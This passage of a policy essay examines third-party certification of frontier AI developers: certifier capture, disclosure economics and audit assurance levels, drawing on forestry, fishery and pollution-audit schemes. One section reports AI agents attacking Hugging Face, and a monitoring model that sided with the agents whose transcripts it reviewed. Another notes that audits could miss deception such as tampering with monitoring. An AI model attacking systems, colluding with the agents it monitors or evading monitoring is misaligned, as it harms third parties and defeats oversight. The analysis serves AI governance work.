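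The reward Ball proposes also doesn't address the reason developers hide their data. It would protect them from tort claims over customers' misuse but not from liability under statutes, which presumably includes copyright. A developer worried about authors' lawsuits would therefore get no protection from them by joining. His list of possible safeguards does include checking training data, but for security vulnerabilities.

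Weil also argues that Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the American product-safety certifier, works even though manufacturers pay it to test their goods, because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it could hurt and so want a strict test. Much of the risk from frontier AI falls on people who never bought it. By the same reasoning, a bank has good reason to prefer a strict scheme for records of model updates, since a badly handled update disrupts the bank. It has less reason to want strict rules on training data, where the injured party is usually an author. Records of failures fall in between, because some failures hurt the customer and others, like the Hugging Face breach, hurt somebody else.

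Hadfield herself, in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), calls for a compulsory national registry of frontier models rather than relying on competing private regulators to obtain disclosure. Developers would have to tell the government, in confidence, what data they used and where it came from, what tests they had run and what risks they knew of, and would face penalties for incomplete or fraudulent answers. Businesses that bought an unregistered model would also face penalties. Because there would be only one registry, developers couldn't choose a more lenient one.

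Andrew Freedman heads Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed verifiers and where Ball is a fellow. He and Hadfield point out that the public learned of the summer's hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic only because the companies chose to reveal them (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026). Competing verifiers would change that only if developers had to use one or had a strong reason to. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a scheme that companies opt into. California's new law, which the California State Senate describes as a voluntary framework, is also opt-in.

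### Walking away, then and now

An American logger that disliked the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) around 2000 had a comfortable alternative in the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), since Home Depot hadn't insisted on any one scheme and most of the American market was outside Home Depot. But the loggers had to build the SFI, fund it through their trade association and persuade buyers to accept it.

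Frontier developers are under even less pressure today, because hardly any buyers require a certificate. If buyers start to, a developer can offer an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which Microsoft already accepts, or wait for a scheme it likes better. It could also certify only the models it sells to banks, much as J.D. Irving left the FSC in one region but not in another. Ball argues for overseeing companies instead of individual models because models change almost weekly. A company-wide certificate would also stop a developer from certifying only some of its models or showing inspectors only its tidiest product.

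Developers could found their own scheme more easily than the loggers did, since a handful of companies would be enough. Buyers might be harder to convince, though, because everyone would know who was behind it. The developers would also have to avoid using it to shut out a competitor, given the antitrust risks.

There are so few frontier developers that people would notice if one left a strict scheme. A retailer might not notice that one of its sawmills had changed labels, but newspapers covering AI would report that OpenAI had dropped a certificate. The news would embarrass the company, but it would lose sales only if its customers objected.

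The earlier Anthropic example shows how much an easier certificate would weaken the pressure to disclose. If the company couldn't resell the capacity that departing customers had used, it would do better to disclose once customers worth 2.2% of revenue were ready to leave. If half of the customers who want a certificate would settle for an easy one, customers who want some certificate would have to account for 4.4% of revenue. If four in five would settle, the figure is 11%, or about $7.5 billion a year. If Anthropic could resell 90% of the capacity, those figures would rise to 44% and 110%, and the second is more than its entire revenue.

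## Certifiers paid by the firms they inspect

Even a strict scheme depends on honest inspectors, and in most of the schemes described so far the applicant chooses and pays them. This creates a risk of certifier capture, in which a certifier or scheme owner serves the firms being inspected instead of the people who rely on the certificate.

A captured certifier can be worse than none, because it gives a careless firm a certificate to show its critics. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026), Bogen and colleagues warn that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

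A firm can influence its inspector through the fees it pays. It can also influence the scheme owner, which may depend on members for income and have some of them on its board. The firm controls what the inspector sees, so even an inspector who takes no money may want to stay on good terms with it.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on fees comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit by an auditor they choose and pay. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the plant's pollution and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

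*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all considered the audit system's results unreliable, even though its rules looked strict. A plant that submitted no audit could lose its water and electricity, auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their licences, and no audit firm could inspect the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, often less than the cost of taking the readings, so some auditors presumably hadn't taken them.

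The researchers worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, choosing the plants at random. 3ie, which helped fund the study, puts the number at 233. For these plants, four things changed:

- The plant had to accept an auditor whom the scheme assigned at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
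- An independent agency repeated a random fifth of the readings, on unannounced visits that usually came within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the agency's.

The agency also made surprise visits to a sample of plants still under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual emissions.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many of these readings sat just below the limit, perhaps because much lower ones would have risked suspicion. Under the new system, the share of false readings fell by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more accurately under the new one, so the old system had not simply attracted dishonest people.

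Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary), and most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants. These plants risked the most from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

The experiment is a limited guide to AI because Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as one package and can't say how much each contributed. They do have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped in the second year. The old three-year limit on using the same audit firm clearly hadn't been enough.

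The other weakness matters more for a voluntary scheme. A plant in Gujarat had to accept its new auditor even if it disliked them, because the law required an audit. A fishery or an AI developer could leave or switch to another scheme, so a voluntary scheme that copied Gujarat's reforms would need more pressure from buyers to keep its members.

### Who paid for the factory audits

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) comes closer to isolating the effect of the fee. It covers nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries, all conducted by one of the world's largest auditing firms. Multinational companies had required these suppliers to follow codes of conduct on matters such as working conditions. The buyer paid for some of the audits, and the supplier or its agent paid for others.

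The researchers compared audits of the same supplier, so that permanent differences between factories wouldn't distort the result. They also controlled for the number of earlier audits, since factories tend to fix problems over time. The average audit reported 6.5 violations.

| What differed about the audit | Change in violations reported |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 0.6 fewer |
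| Someone on the team had audited the supplier before | 0.3 fewer |
| The best-trained member had taken one more training course | 0.14 more |
| An all-female team instead of an all-male one | 0.35 more |
| A mixed team instead of an all-male one | Nearly 0.5 more |

Supplier-paid audits reported about 8% fewer violations, a much smaller effect than in Gujarat and about the same as that of four fewer training courses. But the researchers could count only the violations auditors recorded, and buyer-paid audits may also have missed many. The payer was also not randomly assigned, and suppliers may order audits for different reasons than buyers do.

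All the audits also came from one firm with an international reputation to protect, so the comparison can't show what happens when a supplier hires a laxer firm. The forest managers Isman studied paid extra for lenient certifiers, so letting firms choose their inspector probably does more damage than having them pay for it, although the two usually go together.

The factory audits also show that dishonest inspectors aren't always the problem. Short and colleagues recall a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified under a respected working-conditions standard in 2012. Weeks later, a fire killed hundreds of workers there, some trapped behind locked exits and barred windows. These plainly violated the standard, so the auditors had missed them, ignored them, or come on a day when the doors were open.

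### When the scheme owner needs the label to grow

Supporters of the Marine Stewardship Council rely heavily on the fact that it takes no money from fisheries or certifiers. HuffPost's *Protecting B.C. Salmon Stocks* makes this defense and adds that companies everywhere pay their own outside auditors. The second point is true but not very reassuring, since Duflo and colleagues started from the same observation.

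Companies pay MSC to put its blue logo on their products. The fee depends on the volume of seafood, so MSC earns more when more fish qualifies for certification and sells. *A review of formal objections to Marine Stewardship Council fisheries certifications* (Christian, Ainley and colleagues, 2013) reports that these fees rose from 7% of MSC's budget in 2006 to 49.4%, or $10.2 million, in 2011.

Christian and colleagues say that Walmart's 2006 pledge to buy all its wild-caught fish from MSC-certified fisheries by 2011 also pushed MSC to certify large fisheries more quickly. The pledge gave MSC leverage over fisheries but also a reason to approve them, because Walmart would have been embarrassed to reach its deadline with no certified fish.

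Certifiers have their own financial reason to approve applicants, because one that passes needs annual audits and eventually a reassessment, while one that fails may never come back. Audits of Alaska's large salmon fishery once cost $75,000 a year. Five years of audits at that price would bring in $375,000, about three times the top of MSC's estimated range for the cost of initial certification.

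Christian and colleagues reviewed all 19 formal objections that conservation groups and others had made to certifiers' decisions. Only one, against a Faroese mackerel fishery, stopped a certificate. Fisheries certified despite an objection made up 12% of those with available data, but 35% of the certified catch. About half of that 35% comes from a single fishery, Bering Sea pollock, so the figure is weaker evidence about large fisheries in general than it seems.

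The objection process favoured the certifier. An objector had 15 days to file and by 2013 had to pay about $8,000, down from $15,000. The adjudicator, whom MSC picked from its own list, could uphold an objection to a score only if no reasonable certifier could have given that score. While a certifier was evaluating the Pacific hake fishery, a new assessment was published showing the stock at greater risk than before. The certifier didn't consider it, and the adjudicator ruled that MSC's procedures allowed this.

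These facts don't prove that money influenced anyone. Several co-authors worked for groups that had lost objections, including Oceana, Greenpeace and the Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition, and those objections may have failed because they were wrong. The paper's more persuasive evidence is about the condition of the fish stocks. By MSC's own count, 16% of 45 certified stocks were subject to overfishing and 27% were depleted, though MSC's rules allow a depleted stock to qualify if it is recovering.

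WholeFoods Magazine reported that MSC sent the journal an official response. MSC's current figures are a better defense. It counts objections in 46 completed assessments since 2001 and says four in five led to some change in the assessment. But only two fisheries were denied a certificate as a result, which is still about one in twenty. Objectors can often get a certifier to revise a score or an action plan, but shoppers will nearly always see the logo anyway.

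MSC has also handed the review of objections to Assurance Services International, which is separate from the certifiers. Objections can now cover only how well the certifier did its job, so an objector who thinks the standard itself is too weak has to raise that elsewhere.

Scheme owners usually guard against capture with a balanced board. MSC told World Fishing that its governing bodies must include environmental organisations as well as other sectors, and the FSC's three equal chambers serve the same purpose. This stops one industry from writing the rules alone, but it does less to check the desire to expand the scheme, which a conservationist on the board may share.

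The owner of an AI scheme would depend more on each member than MSC, which had 183 certified fisheries at the end of 2012 and could risk offending one. If ten frontier developers joined and paid equal fees, each would supply a tenth of the owner's income. If fees rose with sales, as MSC's do, one or two companies might supply most of it. The owner could avoid this by relying on grants, but would still find it hard to expel a famous member whose presence had persuaded others to join.

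### An inquiry that took no fee

METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, does more than most inspectors to avoid taking money from the companies it assesses. It relies on donations, but refuses them from employees of frontier AI companies and says it has never accepted funding from an AI company. METR doesn't issue certificates, but a certifier seeking a frontier developer's records of failures would need the same kind of access as METR.

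After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, work at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that METR took no payment but accepted free credits for OpenAI's models and used roughly $400,000 worth.

The team used the credits to have AI agents read the records, because there were about 1,300 transcripts and many were millions of words or word fragments long. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the attackers had also run on that model, and the rest had run on an unreleased research model that METR couldn't query.

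*California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) opens with the $400,000 in credits, which is probably the least worrying part. METR couldn't spend the credits on salaries, and used them to look for things that might embarrass OpenAI. The choice of model was a bigger problem. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case failed to say outright that the agent had acted maliciously. METR didn't catch the model lying, but said that it might have missed a lie.

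Using a different model would have raised other difficulties. OpenAI would probably not want a competitor's system to read its private transcripts. METR could have run a model with published weights on its own machines, but the best of these are some months behind the best closed models, and METR already considered its analysis unreliable.

OpenAI also set the dates that the inquiry covered, agreed the seven questions with METR, and could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR's private report contained over 100 word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased some of the others. The agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards worked, and whether OpenAI had investigated properly.

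OpenAI disclosed more than these terms required. It first provided about 285 selected transcripts. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a much broader search. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. But the team had no way to insist on the better data and got it because OpenAI agreed to provide it.

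METR acknowledged that it relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that it knew during the inquiry that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again. This influenced its decisions about drafting, editing and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models and a good deal of private information. The companies couldn't veto the final report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But each could withdraw at any point before approving the use of its private information, and METR would not reveal that it had done so. These four companies took part to the end, but readers can't know whether any others started and withdrew.

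METR also set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims. It says those claims were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Those would be good reasons to omit them, but readers have to trust that METR would also have omitted flattering claims of the same quality.

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports on AI models, for which METR accepts no compensation. Companies took part in 12 of them. The other three cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen that anyone can download, so METR didn't need permission. An inspector of the leading American models needs the developer's cooperation to see more than the public product.

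### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that frontier developers should let outside evaluators work inside their companies. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. The company could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but couldn't remove a finding because it was unfavourable.

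Embedding auditors in AI companies would solve much of the access problem, but might compromise the auditors' independence. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko (2026, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*) that embedded auditors go to staff drinks and then find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

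The factory data offer some support. Auditors who had inspected a factory before reported 4% fewer violations, even though they had met its managers only during those inspections. But Chiodo also says that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are useless without someone to explain them. An auditor who avoids close contact with a firm's staff may therefore learn very little.

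Amodei's exception for proprietary material would also matter a great deal for training data, because a developer could describe almost any list of sources as proprietary. Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

### Which remedies fix what

Most proposed reforms deal with fees. The table compares how far each would reduce the different kinds of influence if the scheme adopted only that reform.

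| Remedy | Fees | Scheme owner's income | Control of access | Friendships and job offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled payment | Partly | No | No | No |
| Random assignment | Mostly | No | No | Partly |
| Cooling-off periods | No | No | No | Mostly |
| Overseer of auditors | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Clearinghouse | Mostly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Compulsory insurance | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

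**Pooled payment** means that developers pay into a common fund, which pays the inspectors. This would be cheap. Twenty inquiries a year, each with $400,000 of computing, would cost $8 million, or about an hour of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But if developers still choose their inspectors, the inspectors will want to be chosen again, even though the fund pays them. A few large contributors could also threaten to leave the fund.

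The fund also could not buy everything METR received, because some of it required OpenAI's permission. OpenAI raised the team's limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) per minute and switched off safety filters that had blocked some of the analysis.

Random assignment stops firms from picking a lenient inspector or dismissing a strict one, which probably explains much of the reform's effect in Gujarat. The objection is that AI inspectors aren't interchangeable. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs expertise to match every role in the development team, and few organisations have that. A developer might also be assigned an inspector it doesn't trust with its secrets, which would give it a defensible reason to refuse inspection.

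Surprise re-inspections like Gujarat's would be easier to apply to some records than others. If a certifier had confirmed a developer's licences with 100 publishers, a second team could check with 20 of them. But it couldn't repeat an interview with an engineer and expect the same answers, and every extra team would need to see confidential material.

Cooling-off periods prevent people from moving straight from an audit job to a company they have audited, or the other way round. Without them, an evaluator who hopes to work at OpenAI next year may hesitate to annoy it. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods in both directions, along with disclosure of financial ties and standard contract terms. But developers employ many of the people who understand these systems and pay far more than a non-profit can. Young researchers may avoid auditing if a year of it rules out the best-paid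 jobs in their field. In the short run, a strict rule could produce independent inspectors who don't know enough.

Rotating auditors regularly has a similar drawback, since each new team has to learn the company's systems. The factory researchers still recommended it in *Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014) because of what they found about returning auditors. Gujarat's experience suggests that rotation does little by itself.

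An **overseer of auditors** would accredit auditors and punish bad ones. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002, after a run of accounting scandals, to supervise the auditors of public companies. The non-profit would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

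The American reform still let companies choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation of auditors, but it never became law. An overseer therefore has to catch poor work that the payment system still encourages. In frontier AI, the overseer would need its own experts, and the field is so small that it would have to hire them from the auditors or the developers.

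A **clearinghouse** would combine several of these measures. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Garcia and Siegel Singh propose a federal body that would accredit AI auditors, collect fees from developers and assign auditors neutrally. This comes closest to what worked in Gujarat. But paying the fees would be voluntary, so the firms that most need an honest inspector could stay out.

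The proposal is also vulnerable to political influence, as its writers partly acknowledge. They want private auditors to do the inspecting because, they argue, recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence. But the clearinghouse would itself be under direct government oversight, so an administration that wanted to help or punish a particular developer could try to influence the choice of that developer's auditor.

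Compulsory insurance would make inspectors lose money when they underestimate a risk. Weil argues that governments should require developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers stake their own capital on their risk assessments. Suppose an insurer covers a $1 billion claim that has a 2% chance of occurring each year, but carelessly estimates the chance at 0.5%. It will charge about $5 million a year for cover that costs it $20 million a year on average, and so lose $15 million a year. A certifier that made the same mistake would keep its fee unless somebody found out.

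Insurance would also help with access, because a developer that had to be insured couldn't simply refuse to deal with the insurer. It could look for another, but an insurer that asked no questions would have to charge more or expect to lose money.

The usual objection is that an insurer with $5 billion of capital can't lose more than that, so it has little reason to distinguish between a $5 billion accident and a $100 billion one. It will also ignore any harm that nobody can sue over.

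An insurer that covered copyright claims over training data would save money if authors never discovered that a developer had used their books. It would want a list of the developer's sources but would have no reason to publish it.

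## What a certifier learns and what it publishes

A certifier, like an insurer, can learn where a developer got its training data and tell nobody. Even an honest certifier may do this, so getting what it learns to those who need it, the fourth premise, is a separate problem from capture. One well-known economic argument implies that firms will publish their records without being forced to, but another implies that a certifier will publish very little.

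### Why silence ought to look bad

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, imagines a salesman who knows several facts about a product. He can report or conceal each one but can't lie, perhaps because the buyer can test the product. If reporting costs nothing and the buyer can tell when he is holding something back, the buyer assumes that any missing fact is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to reveal everything. Economists call this unravelling, and Grossman published a similar result the same year.

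Suppose five developers keep records of different quality. A bank that could read the records would pay $10 million a year for the best developer's model and $8 million, $6 million, $4 million and $2 million for the others. If no developer shows its records, the bank can't tell them apart and pays each the average, $6 million. The best developer therefore gains by showing its records. The bank now expects the other four models to be worth $5 million on average, so the developer whose model is worth $8 million shows its records too. This continues until only the worst developer is silent, and the bank can infer that its model is worth $2 million.

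*Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a research review by Dranove and Jin (2010), lists eight assumptions behind this result. Hardly any of them clearly holds for frontier AI.

| Assumption | Frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Quality lies on one clear scale | A developer can handle updates well and keep poor records of its data |
| Sellers know their own quality | Developers don't know all the ways their models can fail |
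| Disclosure costs nothing | It can lead to lawsuits and help competitors |
| Sellers don't react strategically to each other | A handful of developers watch one another closely |
| Buyers will pay something for any improvement | A bank may pay nothing extra for better treatment of authors |
| Buyers all want the same thing | Banks, hospitals and individual subscribers want different things |
| Buyers judge silence correctly | Many seem not to hold it against a developer |
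| Everyone knows the range of quality on offer | Outsiders don't know how good or bad the unpublished records are |

The losses from disclosure alone can stop the process early. In the example, suppose every developer that shows its records loses the same amount through legal risk and exposed secrets.

| Cost of showing records | Who shows them | What the bank pays each silent developer |
|---|---|---|
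| Nothing | All but the worst | $2 million |
| $1.5 million | The best three | $3 million |
| $3.5 million | Only the best | $5 million |
| $4.5 million | Nobody | $6 million |

In reality the cost would vary, because a developer that used pirated books would face a bigger legal bill than one that licensed everything. Silence about training data should therefore look even worse than it does in the example. Yet customers kept buying from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which all scored zero on the properties of their data in the 2025 Transparency Index.

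Buyers may not be suspicious enough when information is withheld. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which players with private information revealed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many of the players on the other side were too trusting about the withheld information unless they got repeated feedback. A company buying AI rarely gets that feedback, because it seldom finds out what an undisclosed record contained.

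A developer may also stay silent because it has no findings to disclose. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose product test sometimes gives no clear result. If the test shows that the product is poor, the seller stays quiet and lets buyers think that the test was inconclusive. Similarly, if a developer has published nothing about some type of failure, customers can't tell whether it found a serious problem or never looked for one.

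The same thing happens with much simpler products. Dranove and Jin describe a study of American salad dressings, whose makers could have printed the fat content cheaply and credibly. Many producers of the fattier dressings left it off until a law required it. The fattiest dressings then lost a significant share of their sales, so shoppers had evidently not assumed that unlabelled dressings were the fattiest.

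High-quality sellers sometimes have little reason to disclose either. Dranove and Jin note that they gain nothing from proving their quality if they already have as many customers as they can serve, which may be why some teaching hospitals have been reluctant to support public report cards. Anthropic was in a similar position in 2026, when it couldn't get enough computing capacity for its existing customers.

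A certification scheme can meet two of the conditions in Milgrom's model. Its standard lists the records a developer ought to have, so a missing one is noticeable, and its inspector checks that the records are genuine. The scheme can reduce what lawsuits cost a developer only by keeping the records confidential, and then the public doesn't see them.

Only about half of American health plans voluntarily disclosed their quality through the National Committee for Quality Assurance, which assesses them. Some submitted their data but told the committee not to publish it under their names. The plans that agreed to publication were better on average, but the two groups overlapped enough that a patient couldn't assume a plan that didn't disclose was a bad one.

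### Why a certifier may prefer to say little

Lizzeri (1999) shows in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* that, under certain conditions, a monopoly certifier earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum standard, and that it can keep a large share of the gains from trade.

To see why, suppose a certifier charges the same fee to any of the five developers that pass, and the bank values each uncertified developer at the average for the uncertified group. If the certifier publishes only that a developer passed, the bank pays every certified developer the average for the certified group.

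| What the certifier publishes | Developers that pay | Highest fee each will pay | Certifier's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value of each developer | 3 | $3 million | $9 million |
| Pass at $10 million | 1 | $5 million | $5 million |
| Pass at $8 million | 2 | $5 million | $10 million |
| Pass at $6 million | 3 | $5 million | $15 million |
| Pass at $4 million | 4 | $5 million | $20 million |

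The certifier earns the most by setting the easiest test, which only the worst developer fails. The four that pass are worth $7 million on average, compared with $2 million for the one that fails, so each will pay up to $5 million to be certified. The bank pays $7 million for a certified developer whether it is worth $4 million or $10 million.

The best developer keeps only $2 million after paying the fee. If another certifier offered to publish the developer's exact value for $2 million, the developer would keep $8 million. Lizzeri shows that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure for this kind of reason. But competition also lets companies shop for a lenient certifier, and Dranove and Jin consider its overall effect ambiguous. Even if every rating is honest, a seller that collects several and publishes only the best one misleads buyers.

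How a certifier charges also affects how much it publishes. Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification*, show that a certifier can reveal everything and still earn its maximum if its fee rises with the result. In the example, it could publish exact values and charge the top four developers $8 million, $6 million, $4 million and $2 million, again $20 million in total. Regulators dislike such fees because they reward generous ratings, and proposed flat fees after the 2008 financial crisis. But Pollrich and Strausz find that a profit-maximising certifier restricted to flat fees reveals less.

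Flat fees were part of the reform that made Gujarat's pollution auditors more honest, so an AI scheme that copied that reform should also fix in advance what the certifier must publish. Certifiers in forest and fishery schemes have less control over publication because the scheme owner, a non-profit, sets the rules. But the MSC earns more when more fish carries its logo, so it too has some interest in a certificate that many fisheries can get.

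The models differ in how low a standard they predict. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) finds that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose the test, but that a certifier with no competitors would set a higher standard and test fewer products.

Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, argue that pass/fail certificates can leave the public better informed than exact grades, because middling firms will apply for a pass but not for an exact grade. If applying cost each of the five developers $3.5 million, exact grading would attract only the best, and the bank would learn nothing about how the other four differed. A pass/fail certificate with the pass mark at $6 million would attract three, so the bank could tell the better three from the worse two.

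Harbaugh and Rasmusen point out that Underwriters Laboratories typically keeps its exact test results confidential. They also compare two American energy labels. The voluntary ENERGY STAR label shows only that an appliance meets a standard, while EnergyGuide, which is compulsory on large appliances, gives the exact energy use and expected cost.

### What existing schemes publish

Established schemes vary widely in how much of an inspection they make public.

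| Scheme | What the inspector sees | What anyone can read |
|---|---|---|
| MSC | Fishery records and evidence from scientists and campaigners | The assessment report, with a score and reasons for each indicator |
| FSC | The forest and the company's files | A summary of the audit, with the violations found |
| Fairtrade | Farms and trading records | Whether a company has a valid certificate |
| SOC 2 | Evidence that a company's security controls worked | Usually nothing, though customers can ask for the report |
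| ISO/IEC 42001 | Policies, risk assessments and samples of records | A certificate with the company's name, its scope and its dates |

Publishing audit reports gives outsiders a way to check the certifier as well as the firm. Isman could compare the strictness of FSC's certifiers because the published audits show which certifier inspected each forest and how many violations it reported. Nobody could do the same study with a scheme that published only a list of certified companies.

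A SOC 2 report is an accountant's examination of how a company protects its customers' data. A customer that signs a confidentiality agreement can read which controls the accountant tested and which ones failed. This is far more useful to the customer than a certification logo. An author who suspects that a developer copied her books isn't a customer, so she normally won't get the report.

ISO/IEC 42001 is the certificate that Microsoft accepts from its AI suppliers. The auditor examines how the company assigns responsibility for AI, assesses risks, considers the effects on people and corrects its mistakes. The standard calls for a process for recording where data comes from, but an auditor can confirm that the process exists and that staff follow it without deciding whether the company had the right to use each source. The public sees none of this evidence, and the company chooses which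 products and activities the certificate covers.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had the certificate. Amazon, Google and IBM also hold certificates covering some of their AI products or services. Of these four, only IBM scored any points in the Transparency Index for disclosing the properties of its training data. The certificate doesn't require companies to publish this information, so the other three weren't breaking its rules. But a buyer who relied on the certificate couldn't distinguish IBM, the most open developer in the Index, from three that disclosed nothing about those properties, much as the bank in the example can't tell the $10 million developer from the $4 million one.

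### Four levels of audit

A buyer also needs to know how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. At higher levels, the auditor sees more and relies less on what the company says. The cost estimates for these audits are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can see | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
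| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; its written reasoning; a few internal documents; company statements about training | Undisclosed systems and anything the company hides |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Part of the model's inner workings; samples of logs and training data; past incidents; interviews with staff | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
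| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant decisions, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records and computer hardware; several independent teams can inspect at short notice | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

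A certificate for training-data provenance would need a fairly high assurance level. At AAL-1 the auditor has little more than the company's word about its training. At AAL-2 it could find a pirated book in a sample, but it couldn't rule out others in the rest of the data. It sees all the data only at AAL-3. Records of past incidents become available earlier, at AAL-2.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be ready by the middle of the year, and that AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 if significant investment began soon. Money isn't the obstacle for the largest developers. Anthropic took in about $1 million in revenue every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

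They also want each certificate to specify the model version and safety settings it covers, and the auditor to flag or downgrade it after a significant change until somebody has reviewed the change. That would suit AI better than FSC's five-year certificate with yearly visits, although there is no agreement on how big a change must be to count as significant.

### How much should stay confidential

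Brundage and colleagues think that much of what an auditor sees should never become public. Some details would help criminals get round a model's safeguards. Others fall under privacy law, trade secret protection or export controls. Test questions lose their value if a developer can train its model on them, and in biology the questions and answers may themselves be dangerous. Outsiders would also need expert help to interpret much of the material.

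Other industries already share secrets with inspectors. For example, companies planning a merger let a separate team examine sensitive files in a closed environment, and keep that team away from decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI, with auditors working on the developer's premises or on monitored computers. A newer technique lets a developer and an auditor run a test without revealing their secrets to each other. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried it, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

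The company's board and senior executives would get the full audit report, as would regulators in some cases. The public would get a standard summary of the audit's scope, level of assurance and conclusions, and the auditor would confirm that the summary was fair. An arbitrator could settle disputes over what to remove.

Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. This formalizes the suspicion that unravelling requires, and an auditor is better placed than a customer to apply it because the auditor knows what access it requested. The auditor's conclusion will affect buyers only if the published summary records the refusal.

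Publishing more could have unintended effects. Dranove and Jin cite theoretical work suggesting that a drug company might study side effects less if it had to disclose everything it found. They also cite evidence that public report cards may have encouraged hospitals to avoid the sickest patients. A developer whose incident count appeared in a public ranking might stop looking for incidents.

These are good reasons to keep some documents private, but they don't justify publishing only that a developer passed. Brundage and colleagues themselves say that legitimate reasons fall far short of explaining the current gaps in public reporting. An AI scheme could follow FSC and publish each shortfall and the correction required, without the underlying files. This would let buyers and researchers compare developers and certifiers. It would help authors less, because they need the names of the sources,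 which developers most want to hide.

### What outside evaluators can see

Most outsiders who test frontier models have had far less access than AAL-1 calls for. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. Developers gave a few of them early access, but rarely more than a few weeks before a model's release.

Even the evaluators with privileged access saw little of the company. As far as Brundage and colleagues knew, the deepest arrangements had included models without some safeguards, some written reasoning, a limited set of private documents and a single staff interview. Evaluators rarely if ever saw training data. They also faced practical problems, such as low query limits and models that changed during a test. Companies often wouldn't promise not to train on the evaluators' questions, which could make the same test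 unreliable for later models.

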